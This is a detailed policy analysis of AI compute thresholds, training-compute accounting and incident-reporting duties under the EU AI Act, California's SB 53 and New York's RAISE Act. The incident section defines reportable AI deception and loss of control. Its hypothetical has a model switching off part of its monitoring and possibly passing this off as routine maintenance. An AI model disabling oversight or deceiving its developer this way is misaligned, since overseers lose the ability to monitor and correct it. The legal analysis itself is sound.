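The EU regulates high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, according to how people use them, but it also sets a 10^25 threshold for models. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* omits that threshold when it contrasts Korea's technical thresholds with the EU's focus on use. A bigger difference is that Korea's additional conditions can only take a system out of the rules, while in the EU a judgment about capabilities can take a model out or bring a smaller one in.

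### High-impact capabilities as a moving standard

The EU's 10^25 compute threshold is a proxy for capability. A general-purpose model carries systemic risk under the Act if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The required level therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, and the European Commission confirms in its guidelines that it is not fixed.

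Suppose a French company finishes training a model in October 2026 using 1.5 × 10^25 operations. In 2023 the model would have been among the most capable, but its test results may now be far behind those of the newest models. The company still has to notify the Commission because the compute threshold has not changed. It also has a good case for leaving the systemic-risk class, which it can submit with the notification.

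The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It should supply the model's benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The Commission strongly advises adding any other information relevant to the model's capabilities, such as the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the tools the model will use. The Commission also considers how far above the threshold the model is, so a provider at 1.1 × 10^25 can rebut the presumption more easily than one at 9 × 10^25. Before refusing, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file.

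A successful provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, for example because further training has made the model as capable as its rivals. The Commission can reverse a decision based on incomplete or misleading information.

A provider can't use safeguards to take its model out of the systemic-risk class. If a model could help somebody attack a power grid and the company blocks such requests, the Commission still treats the model as posing the risk and the block as one way of managing it. This is reasonable, because a block can fail and someone who steals the model can remove it. But it leaves providers little room for the other argument the Act allows, that a model with high-impact capabilities poses no systemic risk. A provider could argue that its model has few users, but the definition of systemic risk also covers foreseeable harm to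 health, safety and security, which such a model can still cause.

The standard also applies below 10^25 operations, at least on paper. Suppose a company trains a compact model with 8 × 10^24 operations and it matches the most capable models. On the Commission's reading, the model belongs to the systemic-risk class as soon as it has those capabilities, and the company takes on the extra duties. But the company does not have to notify anyone, because for now only the compute threshold or a sufficiently large modification of a high-impact model triggers notification. The company would have to work out for itself that it had new obligations, and it would have little incentive to check.

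### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can fill that gap by designating a model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act. Annex XIII to the Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's parameters, data, compute, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it, so popularity can count towards designation even if the model's abilities are unremarkable.

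A provider can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after its model is designated, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. Being overtaken by newer models seems to qualify as such a reason, because the standard is relative. A designation based on reach may be harder to contest, since a popular model can keep its users long after better ones appear.

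The European Commission can also designate a model if its provider failed to give the required notice. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine.

### Capability thresholds set by developers

California and New York require each large developer to define its own thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and to describe them in its published framework. Neither state sets a capability level in law. Morrison Foerster describes the two states' required frameworks as identical, and both provide for multitiered thresholds, with stronger precautions at each tier.

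Companies use the same words for different capability thresholds. In the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines two levels of cyberattack capability. A model is "High" if it removes obstacles that limit attackers today, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Google DeepMind calls every threshold in the 2025 editions of its Frontier Safety Framework a "critical capability level". Its cyber threshold covers models that give substantial help to people carrying out high-impact attacks, which is closer to OpenAI's "High" than to its "Critical".

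If both companies announced that a model had reached a critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI's model would be much stronger, but a reader could easily assume that the two were about equally dangerous. Both announcements would be true, and both companies could be complying fully with Californian law.

One argument for letting developers set the levels is that they know their models best. Another is that a legislature that wrote a cyber threshold into law in 2025 would probably have to rewrite it already. A regulator could still get most of the benefit of a common scale by asking each company to publish which of its thresholds is closest to each of its competitors' thresholds. Readers currently have to make that comparison themselves from short descriptions, usually without being able to run the tests.

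### How many models are above the lines

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 operations. When a developer publishes a model's parameter count and the amount of training data, Epoch multiplies the two, much as the Commission does. When a developer publishes the number of chips and the length of training, Epoch works from those. When a developer publishes less, Epoch infers the likely compute partly from the model's benchmark scores. This is a sensible way to count models, but the estimates based on benchmark scores are poor evidence that compute predicts ability, because they already assume it does.

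The count has almost certainly grown since. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold in the following months.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects how much compute developers will use for training and how they will divide it between larger and smaller models. It estimates with 90% confidence that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26 FLOP. The ranges are wide because small changes in yearly growth compound. It is more certain that a fixed threshold will catch more new models each year than the year before. A threshold that covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would catch about 14 to 16 new models in each year of the forecast.

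Sources disagree about how many models had passed 10^26 operations in 2025. While the Korean decree was still a draft, Asia Business Daily reported that no model in Korea or abroad met the standard, although the government expected some to appear. Yet Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took several times 10^26 operations to train. Korean officials may have counted only figures that developers had confirmed, or Epoch's estimate may have been too high. A regulator that waits for confirmed figures will tend to find fewer models above the threshold than one that accepts outside estimates.

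### The pressure to raise the EU threshold

The growing count has put pressure on the Commission to raise the 10^25 threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025 and preferred to handle the threshold separately from its wider simplification of digital law.

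By April 2026 it had still not committed to a change. The legislation that amended the Act in July 2026 could have changed the threshold, but neither the summary of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) nor the account of the amendments in Mondaq (2026) mentions a new compute threshold. The summary covers matters such as delayed rules for high-risk systems and a ban on certain intimate images.

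Those who want the thresholds changed can cite the adopted version of Article 51, which says the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend them when this is necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. That reads like a duty, but the Commission decides when a change is necessary. It could reasonably answer that the relative standard already allows for progress, since providers of older or weaker models can rebut the presumption. That answer gets weaker as the number of such providers grows. If a hundred of them each have to rebut the presumption, the Commission's staff will spend their time on models that nobody considers advanced.

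Raising the threshold to 10^26 would align the EU with California, New York and Korea, so developers could plan around a single number. The Commission would no longer be notified automatically of models between the current threshold and 10^26, and early notice is the main benefit of a compute threshold. It could still designate models that concerned it, but only if it learned of them some other way.

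### Compute as a proxy for risk

Heim and Koessler give the best-known defence of these rules in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training compute rises with a model's capabilities, that companies can measure it and know it before training starts, and that outsiders can verify it. Because compute is an imperfect guide to risk, they argue that a threshold should be a first filter to identify models for closer evaluation, which should then determine what safeguards each model needs.

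Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the thresholds are short-sighted and likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Small models regularly outperform older and much larger ones, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which size. Developers can also improve a model with little additional training compute, for instance by giving it tools or letting it work longer on each answer. If governments do use compute, she would rather they adjust the thresholds as the field changes than write fixed numbers into law.

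Later evidence has given Hooker some support. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, the more capable model, with fewer operations than GPT-4.5, so ranking the two by compute would probably have put them in the wrong order. OpenAI seems to have used a smaller base model and put more effort into the later stages of training, where each operation improved the model more. Epoch expected total training compute to rise again once those later stages grew large enough.

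This is less of a problem for Heim and Koessler than it seems, because a compute threshold used as a filter doesn't have to rank the models above it. Models trained with 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP are both above the EU's threshold, so the Commission can examine each more closely, regardless of which is stronger. The same pair would be a serious problem in California, where the threshold of 10^26 falls between them. If the model at 5 × 10^25 is the stronger one, its developer has no duty under SB 53 to publish anything about it or to report an incident, while the developer of the weaker model has to do both.

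The claim that outsiders can verify compute is also only partly true. A regulator with access to a cloud company's records could probably check a model's total, but the public has to rely on estimates like Epoch's. The disagreement in Korea over the 10^26 threshold suggests that even governments don't always know which models exceed it.

The European Commission's position is close to Heim and Koessler's. It considers compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, but the most suitable one at present, and it plans to keep looking for alternatives that smaller companies could apply easily. Nobody has yet offered another measure that can be used as early as compute. Benchmarks require an existing model, so regulators cannot use them to assess a training run before it starts.

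Hooker's criticism is therefore strongest where a law has a compute threshold and no second step, as in California and New York. The EU has a second step, and Korea has a partial one, since its extra conditions can only exempt systems above the threshold, not add ones below it. The duties in the two states are fairly light, so the developer of a harmless model above 10^26 operations has to do little more than publish a transparency report. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is the more serious mistake, because the state may never hear about an incident that involves it. A state could correct that without lowering the threshold for everyone by letting an agency add a model whose test results match those of models already covered.

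## How training compute is counted

An annex to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines explains which operations count toward a compute threshold and how to estimate them. It gives two formulas and lists what providers should include. California and New York cover the subject in a single sentence, so the same training records can put a model above 10^26 operations by the EU's method and below it on a narrow reading of California's text.

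### Estimating from the chips

One formula starts from the machines that did the work:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N is the number of chips and L is the length of the run in seconds. H is a chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips achieve.

Suppose a company trains a model on 30,000 chips for 70 days, or 6,048,000 seconds. Each chip runs at 40% of its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100.

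30,000 × 6,048,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 7.2 × 10^25

If the number of chips changes during the run, the company calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. If it uses several kinds of chip, it takes a weighted average of their peak speeds.

The company's records show the number of chips and the dates, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed. Utilisation is harder to determine. At 50%, which the Commission assumes in its examples, the total would be 9.0 × 10^25. The term is also ambiguous, because in monitoring software it often means the share of time that a chip is busy. A chip can be busy all day and still reach only 40% of its peak speed. If the company used 100% because its chips were never idle, it would get 1.8 × 10^26, two and a half times the correct total.

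The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Chips can store a number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and many AI chips perform roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second. A company that switches to 8-bit arithmetic may therefore finish training sooner, but its total does not fall. It must use the chip's 8-bit peak speed in the formula and measure utilisation against that speed.

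Counting all operations equally is simple, but it treats a low-precision calculation the same as a high-precision one. California's threshold covers "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not stay below it by training with integers. The EU's threshold refers only to floating-point operations, so it is somewhat unclear how it applies to a model trained largely with integers.

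### Estimating from the model

The other formula needs no information about the machines:

C = 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as 6PD operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which accounts for two of the six operations. The computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic and accounts for the other four.

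For a model with 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25

This matches the estimate from the chips, so the two sets of numbers could describe the same run. A company that has both can check one against the other.

D counts a token each time it is used in training, including repeats. The developer of one model in the Commission's annex made 164 passes through a dataset of 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion. Using the size of the dataset as D would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

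The formula works only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models are sparse, meaning that they consist partly of separate blocks and each token passes through only a few of them. Suppose a sparse model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them for any one token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 3.6 × 10^26 operations, well above California's threshold. Counting only the active ones gives 1.8 × 10^25, less than a fifth of that threshold. The lower figure is correct because unused parameters add no operations. The Commission gives no formula for sparse models, but its general method, which multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, gives the same result.

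The formula also omits the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text the model processes at once. The Commission treats this work as negligible when the model has well over a twelfth as many parameters as there are tokens in that text. This looks like a slip, since a billion-parameter model would pass the test even with a text of a billion tokens. It makes more sense to compare that twelfth with the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token, which is usually in the thousands. A developer that trains on very long documents should therefore count this work separately.

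To save memory, a developer can have its chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. If the chips repeat the whole prediction step, they perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, which brings the run in the example to 9.6 × 10^25 operations. The EU does not require providers to count the repeated work, so a provider that estimates compute from its chip usage should leave it out of the utilisation figure.

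### What counts towards the EU's 10^25

As a general rule, the European Commission expects providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It gives these examples:

| Work | Does the provider have to count it? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Yes | Covers the main run and later training |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes | Includes samples the developer discards |
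| Training weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes | Covers existing weights as well as new ones |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No | It may be impossible to tell from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | No | Applies if the work is purely diagnostic |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | People learn from them, but the model does not |
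| Training the parent model in distillation | No | Applies even if the parent is the same model |
| Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning | No | Covers other auxiliary models too |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | The repeats add nothing to the model |

The Commission says the exclusions may change as technology evolves. Mayer Brown's summary of the guidelines from July 2026 mentions no new counting rule.

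Synthetic data is material that a model generates for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the best 10. Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter per token, since it doesn't update the model's parameters. A 400-billion-parameter model that generates 25 trillion tokens therefore uses about 2 × 10^25 operations.

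A developer could remove that amount from its total by publishing the data. Few would do so for that reason alone, because competitors could then train on the data, but the decision to publish can still change a model's official compute total.

In its examples, the Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model but does not mention the compute used to run one. That compute probably counts under the Commission's general rule, because the reward model's scores help determine how the model being trained changes.

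The general rule also helps with abandoned training. Suppose the run in the example goes wrong in its sixth week and the engineers go back to a copy they saved three days earlier. The discarded three days took about 3 × 10^24 operations but contributed nothing to the finished model, so the provider can probably leave those operations out. An estimate based on chips and dates includes them, so the provider would have to subtract them.

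Merging models can cause double counting. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, makes two copies, trains each with another 10^24 and averages their weights. Adding the total training compute of both copies gives 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold, but counting the shared training once gives 7 × 10^24. The annex does not address this case, but counting the shared training once is more sensible because it happened only once.

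It is also unclear whether training after release counts toward the total. Recital 111 of the AI Act says cumulative compute includes compute used to improve a model "prior to deployment", and a provider could cite this wording to leave out later fine-tuning. But the recital does not list everything that counts, and the Commission tells providers to keep monitoring the total throughout a model's lifecycle, so a provider that stopped counting at release would be taking a risk.

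### Smaller models in the EU

For models without systemic risk, the Commission uses a narrower count that includes only compute directly contributing to parameter updates. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^22 operations to update a small model's parameters and 5 × 10^22 to generate private training data. The broad count would be 1.3 × 10^23, but only the parameter updates count toward the 10^23 criterion, so the model falls below it.

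The Commission requires the broad count whenever a provider is testing for systemic risk. This avoids circularity, because a provider needs the total to know whether its model carries that risk. A company with 9 × 10^24 operations of parameter updates and 2 × 10^24 of private data generation must therefore use 1.1 × 10^25 for that test, which puts its model above the threshold.

The narrow count is easiest to apply to ordinary training on text. In reinforcement learning, it is unclear whether the compute a model uses to produce attempts contributes "directly" to adjusting its parameters. A developer could reasonably argue that it doesn't, just as generating synthetic data doesn't, or that it does, because the parameters can't be adjusted without the attempts.

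### California's single sentence

According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, a developer must count the compute used for the original training run, along with whatever it uses later to fine-tune an earlier foundation model, train it by reinforcement learning or make "other material modifications" to it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the same sentence. Later training can therefore push a model over the threshold even if the original run did not, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes.

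The sentence doesn't mention synthetic data. On a narrow reading, it covers only training and modifying a model, which excludes generating text for the model to learn from. On a wider reading, the list is not exhaustive, because the sentence lists only what the count "shall include", and computing "for" the original run could cover preparing the data. The narrow reading better fits the ordinary meaning of a training run, but the wider one better fits the purpose of the threshold, because private synthetic data can make a model more capable.

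The repeated calculations that save memory are also difficult to classify. The EU excludes them, but the chips perform them during the original run, and California's sentence does not exclude them. The same is true of the three lost days of training. To leave either out, a developer would have to argue that California's sentence covers only the operations needed to produce the model.

Neither state prescribes a formula or a margin of error for counting training compute. Developers do not have to file their totals, so a regulator may never see how a company that considers itself exempt calculated its total.

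New York is better placed than California to fill these gaps. Cooley reports that the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules, while the agency that administers California's law has no similar power. The New York office could publish instructions on counting training compute, although a developer might challenge any that seemed to widen the statute's definition. California's Department of Technology could recommend clearer wording in its annual review of the definition of a frontier model.

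### A 400-billion-parameter model under both laws

The differences matter most for a model near 10^26. For example, the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model might add reinforcement learning after the main run and also generate the private synthetic data described above.

| Work | Operations | EU | California, narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 7.2 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
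| Reinforcement learning | 1.8 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | 2.0 × 10^25 | Counts | Does not count |
| Total under each law | | 1.1 × 10^26 | 9.0 × 10^25 |

In the EU, the synthetic data changes the figure the provider reports but not the provider's duties, because the original run alone was seven times the threshold for systemic risk. In California, it determines whether the developer has to publish a transparency report and report incidents involving the model. On the narrower reading, the total is 9.0 × 10^25, so the model is not a frontier model and neither duty applies. On the wider reading, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and both apply.

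The model could exceed the threshold even on the narrow reading. If the chips repeated the whole prediction step to save memory, they performed 9.6 × 10^25 operations in the original run. Reinforcement learning brings the total to about 1.1 × 10^26, even without the synthetic data. Another 1.1 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning would also take the model past the threshold on any reading.

So the EU's detailed rules make little difference to this model's duties there, while California's brief rule leaves the developer unsure whether the law applies. A cautious developer would assume it does, since publishing a report costs much less than a dispute with the attorney general.

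### The 30% margin

The European Commission lets providers use any method to estimate training compute, as long as they believe the reported figure is accurate to within 30%. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The margin is generous partly because a provider may have to estimate before training ends, when it can only forecast utilisation and the length of the run.

If the provider in the example reports 1.1 × 10^26, the true total may be anywhere from 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.43 × 10^26. That range includes California's threshold of 10^26, so a Californian official who saw the EU notification could not tell from the number alone whether the model was above the threshold, even if the official agreed with the EU about what to count.

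The provider has to give two significant figures, which is more precise than the 30% margin justifies. If one company reports 1.1 × 10^26 and another reports 1.5 × 10^26, the second model's true total could be as low as 1.05 × 10^26, so the first may be the larger of the two. A reader can be certain which total is larger only if one reported figure is more than about 1.86 times the other (1.3 divided by 0.7).

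The margin also affects who has to notify. If a model actually takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, a provider could estimate 9.5 × 10^24, still be within 30%, and not have to notify at that stage. The estimate must reflect the provider's best judgement, so the provider cannot simply choose the most convenient number in the range. A provider whose estimates always fell just below the threshold would need to explain why.

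### Distilled models

To distil a large model into a smaller one, a developer often trains the smaller model on the larger one's answers. The smaller model can gain much of the larger model's ability with a small fraction of the compute, so its own training compute may be a poor guide to what it can do.

The EU excludes the compute used to train a parent model but may count the compute the parent uses to generate training data. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a dense parent with a trillion parameters. It then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations. If the parent generates 3 trillion of those tokens and the company keeps them private, generating them adds 6 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 8.7 × 10^24. If the parent instead generates 5 trillion tokens and the company discards 2 trillion, generation takes 10^25 operations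 and the total rises to about 1.3 × 10^25, so the discarded tokens push the smaller model over the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) instead states that the original model's compute counts for distilled and quantised versions. Quantising a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines. Counting the original compute seems right for quantised models, because their weights come from the original training. For distilled models, it conflicts with the annex, under which providers need not count the parent's training.

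When a provider distils its own model, the firm may still be right to conclude that the smaller variants remain general-purpose models. A smaller version may be part of the original model's lifecycle, and so be covered even if its own training compute is too low to qualify. That reasoning would not apply to a different company that trained a new model on the original model's published answers.

New York expressly covered distilled models at first, then reversed that decision. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original Act also covered models that developers produced by distilling a frontier model, which it described as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The 30-billion-parameter model could have qualified because its parent was trained with more than 10^26 operations, although its own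 training used less than 3% of that amount.

The final text has no such provision. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) concludes that distilled models are therefore outside the law. That is true of the small model in the example, but a distilled model whose own training exceeds 10^26 operations would still meet the definition.

If a developer distils its own frontier model, someone might also argue that the result is a "substantially modified version" of the original and needs a transparency report. The developer could reply that the smaller model has different weights, and that training a second model does not modify the first. The developer's reading is probably the better one, particularly as the legislature removed the words that would have covered such models.

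Removing them was reasonable, because a test of "similar capabilities" is hard to apply and a company that trains on text from the internet may not know how much of it another model wrote. But the removal leaves a gap, because a distilled model can be capable even when its training compute is far below 10^26 operations. The EU could still designate such a model.

### Computation after training

Neither the EU nor California counts the compute a model uses to answer its users. The 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10^11 operations for each token it reads or writes. A 1,000-token answer takes about 8 × 10^14 operations, or about 8 × 10^16 if the model first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning.

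Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and answering takes about two. Once a dense model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it did in training, it has therefore used as much compute on answers as on its original training. This model would reach that point at 90 trillion tokens.

The main argument for leaving inference compute out of the training total is that it measures popularity more than ability. If it were counted, a modest model with enough users could cross a threshold without changing, and its developer could not predict the date before training. The argument for including it is that some models do better on hard problems when they work longer on each answer. Two companies could offer the same model with quite different abilities if one allowed it a hundred times more reasoning, yet their training totals would be identical. A capability test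 would detect this difference better than a larger total, because it could measure the model with the amount of reasoning users actually get.

The boundary is less clear when a provider saves its model's answers to customers and later uses them to train the model further. If the answers are private, they look like synthetic data, and a literal reading of the annex would require the provider to count the compute that produced them. The provider could object that it would have used this compute to serve customers anyway. The annex doesn't mention purpose, but it refers to operations "used to generate the data", so the provider would be sensible to count at least the compute for the answers it selects for training.

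### Estimates by outsiders

People outside a company use the same formulas with worse information. If the developer has published the parameter and token counts, an outsider can come close to the developer's figure for the original run. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that Austria's regulator, RTR, estimates 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. Dividing that by six times 405 billion parameters gives about 15.6 trillion tokens, which a reader can compare with Meta's disclosures about the training data.

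Outsiders may have to estimate a closed model's training compute from news about data centres. Suppose a reporter learns that a company trained a model on 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example. The run lasted 60 to 120 days, and utilisation was probably between 30% and 50%. The lowest values give 7.7 × 10^25 operations and the highest give 5.1 × 10^26, nearly seven times as much. If the three errors are independent, they are unlikely all to be extreme in the same direction, so combining them statistically, assuming each range is equally reliable, narrows the likely total to between about 1.1 × 10^26 and 3.5 × 10^26.

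That would suggest the model is above California's threshold, but only if the chips spent the whole period on the model's original training run. They might have spent a month on experiments, or trained a second model at the same time. An outsider is also unlikely to know how much private synthetic data the company generated or discarded, and so cannot reproduce the EU's count. When the hardware is also unknown, an estimate like Epoch AI's may rest partly on benchmark scores, which makes it even less certain.

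Counts of models above a compute threshold have the same problems. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, an article on the EU guidelines, reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations and another 126 that might be. More than a third of these models were uncertain cases, even though the threshold is low enough to include many models whose developers publish detailed specifications.

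Training compute is even harder to determine for the largest closed models. Their developers have not officially published exact figures, so the numbers in circulation are estimates, according to Digital Magazin. For GPT-6 Astra and the other leading closed models of 2026, there appears to be no public estimate with a stated margin of error. These models are presumably far above 10^25 FLOP and probably above 10^26, given how many earlier models passed the lower figure. But a public list of their training compute would consist mostly of guesses, and the notifications to the EU, which contain better figures, are confidential.

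## Which incidents must be reported

A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold must also report certain incidents involving it. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU define those incidents mainly by the harm they cause, such as a death or serious damage to property. But the best-known incidents of 2026 were break-ins by AI agents that apparently injured nobody, and they fit the definitions poorly.

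### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 requires all frontier developers, not only the large ones, to report a "critical safety incident". AGORA's copy of the law lists four kinds, none of which depends on whether the developer has deployed the model:

| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or someone changing or stealing them | Death or bodily injury |
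| A catastrophic risk that comes true | Harm resulting from it |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk |

The theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only once somebody is hurt as a result. If a criminal gang copied the weights and announced that it would use them to design a weapon, the theft would not yet count. California's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger would not apply either, because it covers only danger posed by a critical safety incident.

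A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
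- evade the control of its developer or user

The harm has to come from a single incident, so a model that carried out a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each might not meet the test, even though the losses would total $2 billion. According to Gluck, a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

The law is less clear about how much harm must occur before a developer has to report. It covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". On a strict reading, the risk materializes only when more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured, or losses pass $1 billion. On a looser reading, a cyberattack that engineers stopped after $20 million of damage would count if it could have caused more than $1 billion, because the risk had started to materialize. The looser reading would be more useful to an emergency office, but the strict one fits the law's wording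 better.

A developer must report a loss of control that causes even one minor injury. If a model that runs warehouse machinery stops following its operators' commands and a worker breaks a finger, the developer has to report it. If the same model destroys $900 million of goods and nobody is hurt, the developer doesn't, because the damage is below $1 billion. Gluck's comparison chart includes "loss of property" in its summary of this item, which implies that the second case is reportable too, but the statute doesn't contain those words.

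Deception can be reportable without causing harm, but only if it meets four conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer, so lying to a customer doesn't count. It must do so to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The behaviour must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is the hardest condition to apply.

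Under the exception for evaluations, researchers don't have to report deception that their tests were designed to elicit. For example, if a safety team tests whether a model will disable its monitoring, and it does, that isn't a reportable incident. The exception is limited to tests designed to elicit this kind of deception, so it doesn't apply if a model hides its actions from the monitors during a test of its chemistry knowledge.

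In the running example, the model switched off part of its monitoring on 20 March. Whether this must be reported depends partly on whether the model deceived the developer. If it used an ordinary command that appears in the logs, it got around a control without obviously deceiving anyone. If it described the change as routine maintenance, that was deception, and the developer would then have to judge whether catastrophic risk had increased. SB 53 provides no baseline for that judgment. The developer could compare the model with its predecessor, with the published risk assessment, or with what staff believed the day before, and get three different answers.

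### New York's 72 hours and California's 15 days

New York's definition, in the bill text published by the New York State Senate, lists the same four kinds of incident, word for word. Gluck's chart marks the definitions as identical but also lists a New York requirement for "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk. That phrase appears in neither the Act's definitions nor its section on reporting, and may be left over from the 2025 bill. The closest wording is the condition on deception, which is the same in both states.

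The deadlines differ much more. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give them 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has (IRMI, *NY RAISE Act Critical Safety Incident Reporting*). Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, with a report due only when an incident had definitely happened. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the shorter deadline and the reasonable-belief test as concessions that legislative leaders won from her.

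Suppose the engineer in the running example finds the altered monitoring at noon on 22 March, and the company's investigators confirm on 26 March that the model deceived its developer. If what she saw was enough for a reasonable belief, New York's deadline is noon on 25 March, before the investigators finish. California's deadline is 6 April if "discovering" an incident means finding the event, or 10 April if it means finding out that the event qualifies.

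New York's legislators joined the two starting points with "or", so a company could argue that it may use the later one. That reading would make the reasonable-belief test almost pointless, and legislators added the test to make the law stricter, so the earlier date is safer. A company can't delay that date by declining to reach a conclusion, because the deadline depends on what the facts support. But neither state specifies whose knowledge counts. If the engineer tells nobody until 29 March, the company might claim it only learned of the event then.

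Some reports filed under a 72-hour deadline will turn out to be wrong or incomplete, so both states let developers file an amended report when they learn more.

Both states also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours about an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. That authority may not be the office that handles ordinary incident reports, and the developer probably has to file the ordinary report as well.

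California and New York can each let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's own, if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. New York would still require a copy of each federal report. California's law has no such requirement, so the state might stop receiving reports from developers that chose the federal standard.

### Serious incidents in the EU

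Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under Union law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

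In the warehouse examples, destroying $900 million of stock is serious harm to property, so the loss counts in the EU but not in California. A broken finger counts in California but may not be serious enough for the EU. The EU's item on fundamental rights has no counterpart in California. A recruitment tool that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity could meet that item without injuring anybody. The EU has no separate item for deception, though, so a model that deceives its developer but causes none of the listed outcomes doesn't meet the EU definition.

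Article 55 requires a company whose general-purpose model carries systemic risk to tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay". Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report incidents to the authorities that supervise products in each member state. If one company built a recruitment tool on another company's very large model, both could have to report the same incident, each to a different authority. The rules for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027 at the earliest, so for now the Article 55 duty is the important one for frontier developers.

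The definition refers to systems, but Article 55 applies to providers of models. A provider may know little about a system that a customer built, and may learn of an incident from that customer or the news.

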